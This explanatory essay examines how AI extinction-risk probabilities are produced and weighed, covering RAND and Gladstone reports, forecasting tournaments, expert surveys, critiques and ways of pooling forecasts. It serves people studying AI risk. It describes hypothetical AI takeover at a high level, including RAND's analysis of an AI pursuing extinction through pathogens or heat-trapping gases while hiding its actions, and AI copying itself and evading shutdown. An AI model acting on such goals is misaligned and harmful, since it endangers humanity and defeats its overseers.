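The percentages for AI in the RAND assessment come from other researchers' surveys. Near the end of the chapter, the assessment reports that the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in Grace's 2016 and 2022 surveys and 2% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. It presents these figures as an indication of AI researchers' opinions and does not adopt any of them.

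The RAND report also cites a study in which 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. These details match the expert group in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If that is the source, the 5% was the median of the AI specialists alone, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters in the same tournament gave 0.73%, which the passage does not mention.

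The specialists' 5% estimate, for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, covers almost the same period as the RAND team's own 30-year judgment, and a more severe event. One definition of global catastrophe that the team uses, alongside other measures, starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and a tenth of humanity is 80 times as many deaths. The estimate appears on the same page as the team's finding of no compelling evidence for a takeover within 30 years. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could kill people without taking over, and the specialists may have relied on arguments that the RAND team did not count as evidence.

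The 5% risk attributed to a Homeland Security report comes from Grace's survey or the tournament. The report adds no new evidence for that figure, so the report and its source together provide only one estimate.

### Why AI extinction fits badly in a risk register

Many governments keep a national risk register, a list of possible emergencies that helps officials decide what to prepare for. In the usual method, which the UK follows, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. They estimate the chance that it will happen within the next few years, score the damage it would do, and plot likelihood and impact on a grid divided into bands. The lowest likelihood band might cover everything below 0.2%, for example, and the highest impact band everything above 1,000 deaths.

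Scoring likelihood on a grid works fairly well for floods, because officials can count past floods, adjust the count for a changing climate, and check after a few years whether their estimates were reasonable. Officials have no past cases to count for an event that has never happened, so the score has to come from expert opinion. The grid displays that score the same way as one based on a century of river measurements.

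The short period causes another problem, because an official who believes AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 would still have to mark it as very unlikely. Spread evenly over the 74 years from 2026, that 5% gives a chance of about 0.35% in any five-year period. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 0.03%, which falls in the lowest band of the example. Both groups in the tournament placed more than half of the century's risk of AI catastrophe after 2050, so the figure for the next five years should probably be lower still.

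The bands also group very different risks together. A risk of one in a thousand and a risk of one in a million would both go in the lowest band for likelihood, and an accident that kills 2,000 people would get the same top score for impact as human extinction. It is also unclear where AI belongs on the list, because a pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI already counts as pandemic risk. Willis and colleagues note that FEMA's national assessment of threats is limited to effects on the United States, while their own assessment had to measure effects on the world.

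The RAND team therefore drew a different chart for its six hazards, with one axis for how much of the world a disaster would affect and the other for how good the evidence is. The team recommends making plans and strategies for risks where the evidence is adequate, funding research where it isn't, and designing adaptable plans where the uncertainty may never go away. The chart represents what is known about AI more accurately than a likelihood score would, but it doesn't show whether a risk with poor evidence has a large or tiny probability.

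### The 4% to 20% from Gladstone AI

The US State Department also commissioned a report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024). According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the department commissioned it in November 2022 from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that had existed for about a year. *Defense in Depth* draws on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and research organisations.

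According to a disclaimer on the title page, the authors wrote the report for the State Department to review, they alone are responsible for its contents, and their views "do not reflect the views" of the department or the US government. A State Department official repeated this to CNN. Headlines such as "State Department warns of extinction" are therefore wrong, although the department paid for the report.

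The report's main claim, as quoted in Egan's CNN article *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, is that the most advanced AI systems could, in a worst case, threaten the human species with extinction. Its executive summary gives no probability of extinction. In the summary, Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks as including events "up to and including" those that would lead to extinction, and they call the timescale and degree of the risk "highly uncertain". They ask for emergency safeguards, a new regulatory agency and an international treaty system, citing the need for a wide margin of safety.

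According to Egan, Gladstone privately asked experts at the leading AI companies for their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their answers, the report's best-known figures, ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone cautioned in the report that these estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

The pollsters described the poll in different words in their own account, which circulated online after the report came out. They said they had "quietly polled a handful" of researchers in December about the chance that "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. Neither account gives an exact number of respondents, which could be three or a dozen, and it is unclear where most of their answers fell.

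The two wordings describe different events. If an incident in 2024 had global and irreversible effects, people could have noticed it at the time. But the world could have started on a path to catastrophe in 2024 without anybody knowing for twenty years, for example because a company made a decision it could no longer reverse. Respondents who had the second event in mind could reasonably have given a higher probability. Neither wording mentions extinction, and a lasting change in world politics might count as global and irreversible.

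Gladstone's question covered a single year. A yearly risk of 4% would compound to about 34% over ten years, and a yearly risk of 20% to about 89%. But the respondents probably did not mean that every later year would be equally dangerous, so it would be a mistake to build a longer forecast from their answers. Even the one-year figures are far higher than the 0.35% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. Part of the difference must come from the milder or vaguer event in Gladstone's question, and part may come from whom Gladstone asked.

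No AI incident in 2024 had obvious global and irreversible effects, which counts slightly against the higher answers if respondents understood the question that way. A 4% estimate implies a 96% chance of no such incident, so one year without one does not refute it. But the figure was for 2024, and anyone who quotes it as the present risk of extinction has changed the event, the period and, usually, the source.

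The two American reports of 2024 give very different impressions. The State Department's contractor saw "a clear and urgent need" for the government to intervene, while Homeland Security's contractor found no compelling evidence of an AI takeover within 30 years. People on either side can cite a government-commissioned report, but both departments' disclaimers apply.

### When the percentage counts people

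In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 people who work in national security. It covers military, cyber, intelligence and weapons risks. The respondents have first-hand knowledge of government, but they gave personal opinions, so this is not a government estimate either.

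According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of respondents put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above their own threshold for continuing the push for US leadership in AI. The figure shows how many practitioners find the risk too high by their own standards. Each respondent could choose a different threshold, so readers cannot work out a probability of catastrophe from the 61%. For example, a respondent who tolerates a 1% risk and estimates 2% is among those counted, while one who tolerates 20% and estimates 15% is not, despite thinking a catastrophe much more likely.

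Tkeshelashvili adds that many respondents had changed their predictions in the months before. She also says that recent cybersecurity incidents in which people lost control of advanced models all happened after the survey closed, and she is sure they would have influenced the results.

CNN's article on Gladstone has a similar figure: 42% of the chief executives surveyed at a Yale meeting in 2023 said AI has the *potential* to destroy humanity within five to ten years. This figure is easy to misuse, because an executive who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand could have agreed.

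### RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which people sometimes confuse with the assessment for Congress. Michael Vermeer, a co-author, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that he proposed the project himself, and he mentions no government client. RAND does much of its work for governments, but without evidence that one ordered this study, it should count as RAND's own research.

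The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They assumed an AI whose goal is to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They did not count a collapse of civilisation with survivors as extinction.

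They first considered nuclear weapons and concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were a more plausible route. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could be enough for the species to recover. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of today's population to get below the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread it fast. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI would have to infect or kill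 in some other way.

The third route was for an AI to warm the climate on purpose. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would leave humans nowhere to live. The AI would have to arrange their production without international monitors stopping it.

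The team found two routes that might work, both extremely hard and neither possible by accident. They also concluded that the AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

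None of this gives a probability, and Vermeer says his team doubted the value of forecasts such as the usual 0 to 10% by 2100. But someone who already has an estimate can check it against the four conditions. If all four are necessary for an attack of this kind, its probability can't be higher than that of the least likely condition. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance that any AI will ever adopt extinction as an objective can't consistently give a 5% chance of extinction by such an attack. Multiplying the four separate probabilities would usually give too low a result, because an AI that is good at persuading people is also more likely to gain control of factories and weapons.

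News coverage presented the study as a statement about likelihood. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) described three "simulations" and reported that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Vermeer describes an analysis of what each route would require. Finding that something is "very hard" is different from finding that it is "unlikely", because a very hard task can still be likely if people have the motivation and the means. Hundreds of people climb Everest every year, for example.

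Critics object that the team looked at only three routes, while an AI more capable than its designers might find others. They also argue that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. For example, the Netherlands, with about nine million people, surrendered to Germany in 1940 after an air raid on Rotterdam killed around a thousand. Critics argue that an AI in control could then take as long as it needed to kill everyone, and the isolated communities that make a pandemic survivable would have no one to protect them.

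This is a strong objection to using the study as evidence that extinction is improbable. To show that AI could not kill everyone, the team would have had to rule out every route, including slow ones that begin after humans have lost control. The objection is much weaker against the team's positive findings, because if a combination of pathogens or gases could end humanity, that remains true however many other routes there are. The critics still need a reason to expect the AI to gain control, and the RAND team did not try to estimate how likely that is.

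### How a Delphi study works

RAND developed the Delphi method in the early Cold War to collect expert judgments without putting the experts in the same room. The experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers in later rounds, as in the study by Saeri and colleagues. The organisers usually summarise the answers and reasons between rounds, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or once the answers settle.

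Anonymity in a Delphi panel is meant to stop people from deferring to a famous colleague or defending a position just because they have stated it publicly. Participants in the 2022 tournament argued with teammates directly, whereas Delphi panellists see only what the organisers pass on. This takes less time and avoids arguments, but it gives the organisers more influence through the questions they ask and the summaries they write.

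Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, used the method with 24 US experts on AI technology and policy. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the experts judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure that might make AI developers reduce the probability of a catastrophe. They rated the desirability and feasibility of most measures as uncertain. They found rewards for finding and disclosing risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising, and rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI lowest. They saw little chance of comprehensive federal action within five to ten years.

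The organisers asked 24 experts about measures to reduce the probability of AI catastrophe, and the published summary contains no estimate of the probability itself. The experts' answers still bear indirectly on such estimates. Many of the less worried forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected regulation to slow AI or people to refuse to use dangerous systems. A forecaster who relies on American federal law for that regulation has to explain why the 24 experts are wrong.

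By the last round, the experts had become more sceptical that most measures were feasible. They may have read good arguments from one another, or the doubters may have been more persuasive than their arguments justified. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is weak evidence for the same reason. If five panellists start at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, and each moves halfway towards the median simply because it is the median, their answers become 5.5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 35%, and the range halves without anyone having learned anything about AI.

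A Delphi panel can also estimate probabilities, as the 272 experts did for Saeri and colleagues. Anyone who uses such a result should look for both the first-round and final answers, and the reasons experts gave for changing their minds.

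## Judging whose estimates deserve weight

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament thought human extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Choosing between the two estimates requires a reason to trust one group more. That reason could be the superforecasters' track record, the experts' knowledge of the subject, or better arguments on one side.

### The first 38 results

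By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known, covering AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the third percentile.

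On AI, both groups expected too little.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
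| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

*Probability that each group gave to the outcome that occurred.*

The experts better predicted how fast AI would improve, giving these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability on average as the superforecasters did. Underestimating how quickly language models would improve is enough to get all four questions wrong, so multiplying the four ratios overstates the evidence. Doing so would make the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'.

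In green technology, experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made the experts' forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

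Neither predicting "no change" nor extending a trend helps estimate the risk of extinction. Predicting "no change" would always mean predicting survival. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths for a good trend line. Such a line would probably imply a tiny risk, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems people worry about.

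### Why a correlation near zero favours nobody

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The best forecasters did not cluster around one estimate of extinction risk, so a participant's accuracy score gives no reason to raise or lower an estimate. If they had clustered near 0.1%, or near 10%, that would have been some reason to move towards them. Either the low or the high estimates may still be much closer to the truth, but we can't tell which from these 38 questions.

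The study could also have been too small to find a real link. Luck has a large effect on a score from 38 questions, and the participants differed so little in skill that any correlation with it would be hard to detect. The superforecasters' reputation is also limited as evidence, because they earned it on short-term questions. In one of their main competitions, the average question was open for 214 days.

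More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have misjudged the speed of AI again. But different expectations about speed explain only part of the gap on extinction, since the superforecasters' median estimate of that risk rose to just 1% when they had to assume such AI by 2070.

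Clancy had to choose between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures for *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, and thinks the experts are more likely to be wrong. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance to a kind of catastrophe with no obvious link to AI, while the least worried third gave 0.01%, so some people may give high probabilities to disasters in general. Clancy adds that a superforecaster who was too optimistic about everything would have lost points on ordinary questions and learned from it.

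The fourteenfold difference is a good reason to discount some individual estimates. It explains less of the gap between experts and superforecasters, because the two groups gave nearly the same probability of extinction from natural causes. Forecasters would also learn little about extinction from losing points on questions about elections.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, one side consisted of 11 tournament participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. For the other side, the researchers looked for people likely to put the risk of existential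 catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and ended up with 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided any larger population is. Some commenters on the tournament's results had suggested that participants who disagreed had not engaged with each other enough. The project was partly a test of whether more serious debate would narrow the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. In about 35 moderated video calls, a member of each group had to summarise the other's views.

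Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

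Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason for the stalemate, since each side could list most of the other's best arguments in a final survey. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case left out the argument that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' leading argument was the reverse, that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side treated the outcome it expected as the default and asked the other to justify every step away from it.

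The groups' median probabilities of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 1% and 32%, so their disagreement was not about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Nearly all of these had to resolve by 2030. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

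A good crux has to matter to the forecaster, and its answer has to be uncertain. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice sees a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, in which case she would raise her 20% to 28%. Her estimate if this doesn't happen follows from the other numbers, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%:

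(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%

The "value of information" of a crux is the amount of uncertainty that Alice expects it to remove. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability *p* is H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log (1 − *p*), which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. For Alice, the value of the crux is

H(20%) − [0.35 × H(28%) + 0.65 × H(15.7%)]

With logarithms to base 10, this is 0.0045. An infallible oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all her uncertainty, which is H(20%), or 0.217. The crux is therefore worth about 2% as much as the oracle, which was typical of the worried group's best questions.

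A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much closer two people should expect their estimates to be once they know the answer to a question. The highest-scoring crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues work through this question for a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant called Yael.

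| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the organisers combine into about 22%. The expected gap in 2030 is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, about one point less than now. The organisers report 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, probably because their score uses logarithms. By either calculation, the best crux is expected to close about 5% of the gap.

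Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where the evaluators find nothing alarming and Yael lowers their estimate slightly. If the evaluators do find the abilities, the gap between Yael and Blake grows. But Blake is unusually hard to move. After such a finding, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, while the worried group's median would be 25%. The disagreement would barely change in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' odds would fall from about 330 to about 33.

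The best crux scored so low partly because a sceptic's expected change of mind has to be small. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would be inconsistent to see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The year 2030 is also early for a question about 2100. The 5% is for one question at a time, and the organisers did not ask how people would react to several surprises together. Much more than 5% of the gap could therefore close by 2030.

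For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would go up to 1% if the median superforecaster reached 5% by 2030. The worried group's median would fall to 6% if three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their estimates. That change would not move the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would follow trusted peers mainly because those peers would only change their minds after learning something new. That is sensible, but it makes agreement within either group weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

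The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required tests of AI systems before release, though both are popular topics.

### Broader harms and longer periods

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics put the chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the worried group put it at 88%. The organisers also asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of three harms within the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median answer was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the worried group.

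Much of the disagreement is about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. A sceptic who expects this to happen in 2450 can consider AI very dangerous and still put the risk before 2100 near zero.

The question behind the 30% covered a longer period and also included milder harms. We can't tell how much each change contributed, so the figure shouldn't be read as a prediction of extinction. Nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, either. But the answers show that a low figure for 2100 is a poor guide to how much someone worries. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance.

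### Different starting assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

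Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this last difference meant. One suspected the worried group of special pleading unless it also trusts long arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so their argument will have more steps whether or not they generally favor long ones. The first reader also thought an argument that fails to persuade smart people with a good forecasting record is probably not good enough.

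The sceptics' forecasting record would be a strong point in their favour if it covered this kind of question. The tournament results suggest that expecting slow change is generally sound, since a rule of predicting no change did as well as the typical forecaster, but it misled people on AI benchmarks. The sceptics' expectation of slow change is therefore least reliable on AI, the subject in dispute. This doesn't make the worried group's comparison with large mammals a good one, since people could still control an AI that wins mathematics medals.

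### Does knowing more about AI safety raise the estimate?

Some worried researchers think the sceptics haven't learned enough about the problem. Severin Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* seems to support them. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. He asked them to rate how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, but did not ask for probabilities.

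The answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that we can always switch off, and others as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who knew less about AI safety more often saw AI as a tool. For example, 41% of those with little knowledge of "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than humans) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the term fairly well.

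Most participants (63%) had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Field's data are too weak to support his suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About ten participants were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that supported Field's work. They know the vocabulary and worry about the risk, so they may have produced part of the correlation. People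 who already worry are also more likely to read about AI safety.

Field included a small experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the data could not show that any text had an effect. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration spent 80 hours on the question and their estimates stayed near 0.1%. The organisers had picked them for their low estimates, so they may be unusually stubborn, but they show that a person can know the arguments well and still reject them.

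Field's survey was also limited by its small sample and 10% response rate, and only 87 people reached its final third. It found that the safety researchers, for their part, knew less than other participants about some standard machine-learning methods. Few people in the sample knew both how AI systems work and how they might cause a disaster.

### Who ends up in each group

People choose their professions partly because of what they already believe. Those who expect AI to change the world have a reason to study it, and those who expect a catastrophe have a reason to work on AI safety, where most of their colleagues will agree with them. A high p(doom) can also become a sign of commitment to the cause. Forecasting also attracts people interested in existential risk, which could raise even the superforecasters' estimates.

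Other pressures lower the estimates. A person who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, so the most worried may leave the industry or never join. Those who stay earn salaries and often own shares, which gives them a motive to believe the work is safe. The superforecasters earned their title on short-term questions, where expecting little to change is usually a good strategy, so the selection process may favour people who are slow to believe in any sudden catastrophe.

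Nobody has measured these effects, so we don't know which is larger in any group. They explain why people hold a view, but they don't show that the view is wrong. Many volcanologists presumably chose their subject because volcanoes impressed them, which doesn't make them wrong about the danger.

### The argument for keeping the numbers out of policy

If no group has earned special trust, perhaps governments should ignore all their estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they worry about governments restricting people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, based on a number that nobody can justify to those who lose out.

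They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does. AI extinction has no suitable reference class (a set of similar cases to count). Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, they argue, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A second way to estimate the probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some people estimate how much computing power would match a human brain, but those estimates don't show whether people could control an AI with that much power.

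The last reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event as different as human extinction, and that ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under a logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

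The objection about reference classes and theory holds up well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, including existential ones, also acknowledges that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom). The tournament's results since 2022 show that forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their views on extinction, which strengthens the point about track records.

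The calculation about tiny risks proves less than it seems to, because its two forecasters answer different questions and differences in luck between the two sets swamp the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score, or about a thousand if every question was about an event with a true probability below 1%. Organisers could run such a test on rare accidents or financial shocks. The main obstacle is that nobody knows whether skill on those questions would carry over to forecasting AI extinction, which is the reference-class problem again.

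Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules inflate the estimates, because a forecaster with a wide range of possible values gains by reporting something near the top of it. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The best number to report is the mean, about 2.8%, although three of the four values are lower. The mean is also the right number to use when deciding what to do, since the 10% case might be true, so reporting it isn't inflation. But a single figure can depend almost entirely on the most pessimistic quarter of a forecaster's probability distribution.

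They discuss only the biases that would make estimates too high, arguing that people who use high estimates to justify restrictions have the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it is no reason to think the true risk is lower than the estimates. If a government has to use somebody's figures, they prefer those of superforecasters to those of AI experts, because earlier research found that trained forecasters were more accurate than specialists. But in the tournament the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI.

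### What the replies establish

Any policy on AI rests on some judgment of the risk, even if nobody states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgment when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. This is right, so the unreliability of the forecasts supports neither restricting AI development nor leaving it unrestricted. The objection doesn't undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's more modest advice, which is to look for policies that help across a range of possible risk levels. The same reader added that the range should include high risks as well as negligible ones.

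Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities in policy, partly because they provide accountability by letting us track who predicts AI progress well. She worked at Metaculus when she wrote it, so she had a professional interest in the conclusion. Such tracking works for milestones, as the 38 resolved questions show, but not for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of milestones.

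Disagreements are also easier to see in numbers than in words. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They use the story to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But without the number, listeners would have taken "techno-optimist" to mean that she saw almost no danger. Similarly, both groups in the 2023 collaboration could have agreed that AI poses "a serious risk" and never discovered that their estimates differed by a factor of more than 150.

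A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that to choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. Better forecasts of p(doom) would not provide this, because an overall probability already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do. If we were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the risk from asteroids would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them.

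The conditional forecasts in the 2023 collaboration don't show how much participants expected an event itself to change the risk. For example, the worried group's median was 9% if an enforced international agreement paused AI research for at least six months by 2030, and about 22% if not, but this doesn't mean they expected the pause itself to cut the risk by 13 points. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took into account everything the event would reveal about the world. A world that agrees on a pause probably also takes the danger seriously in other ways, and it would be safer even if the pause achieved nothing.

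## Combining many forecasts of one question

If no group of forecasters has earned special trust, one option is to ask many people and pool their answers. The best-known figures from Grace's surveys, the 2022 tournament and Metaculus are already pooled, mostly as medians, and another pooling rule could have produced a very different figure from the same answers. For example, five forecasts of 0.1%, 0.5%, 3%, 10% and 50%, a fairly ordinary spread for extinction from AI, combine to anything from 0.5% to almost 13%, depending on the rule.

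### The rules

The arithmetic mean of *n* forecasts is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The mean of the five forecasts is 12.7%, and 10 of those points come from the one person who said 50%. The mean is the right choice if one forecaster has the true probability and you have no idea which one.

The median is 3%. It ignores how far away the other forecasts are, so it suits a group whose extreme numbers you don't trust.

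A trimmed mean leaves out equal numbers of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. Leaving out the 0.1% and the 50% gives (0.5% + 3% + 10%) / 3, or 4.5%. Trimming makes sense if the extreme answers are mostly typing errors, jokes or misreadings. But on AI risk, some extreme answers are the considered views of people who have worked on the subject for years.

For the geometric mean of odds, you convert each probability to odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root:

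*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The odds of the five forecasts are about 0.001, 0.005, 0.031, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.028, which converts to a probability of 2.7% using *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so some writers call this method "averaging log odds". The rule does not discount extreme forecasts, so someone who says 0.1% instead of 1% needs good grounds for making the odds ten times lower.

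Any of these rules can give more weight to forecasters with better records. A weighted mean is *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1. In a weighted geometric mean, you raise each person's odds to the power of their weight before multiplying. If the person who said 0.5% has the best record and gets three times as much weight as each of the others, the mean falls to 9.2% and the geometric mean of odds to 1.7%.

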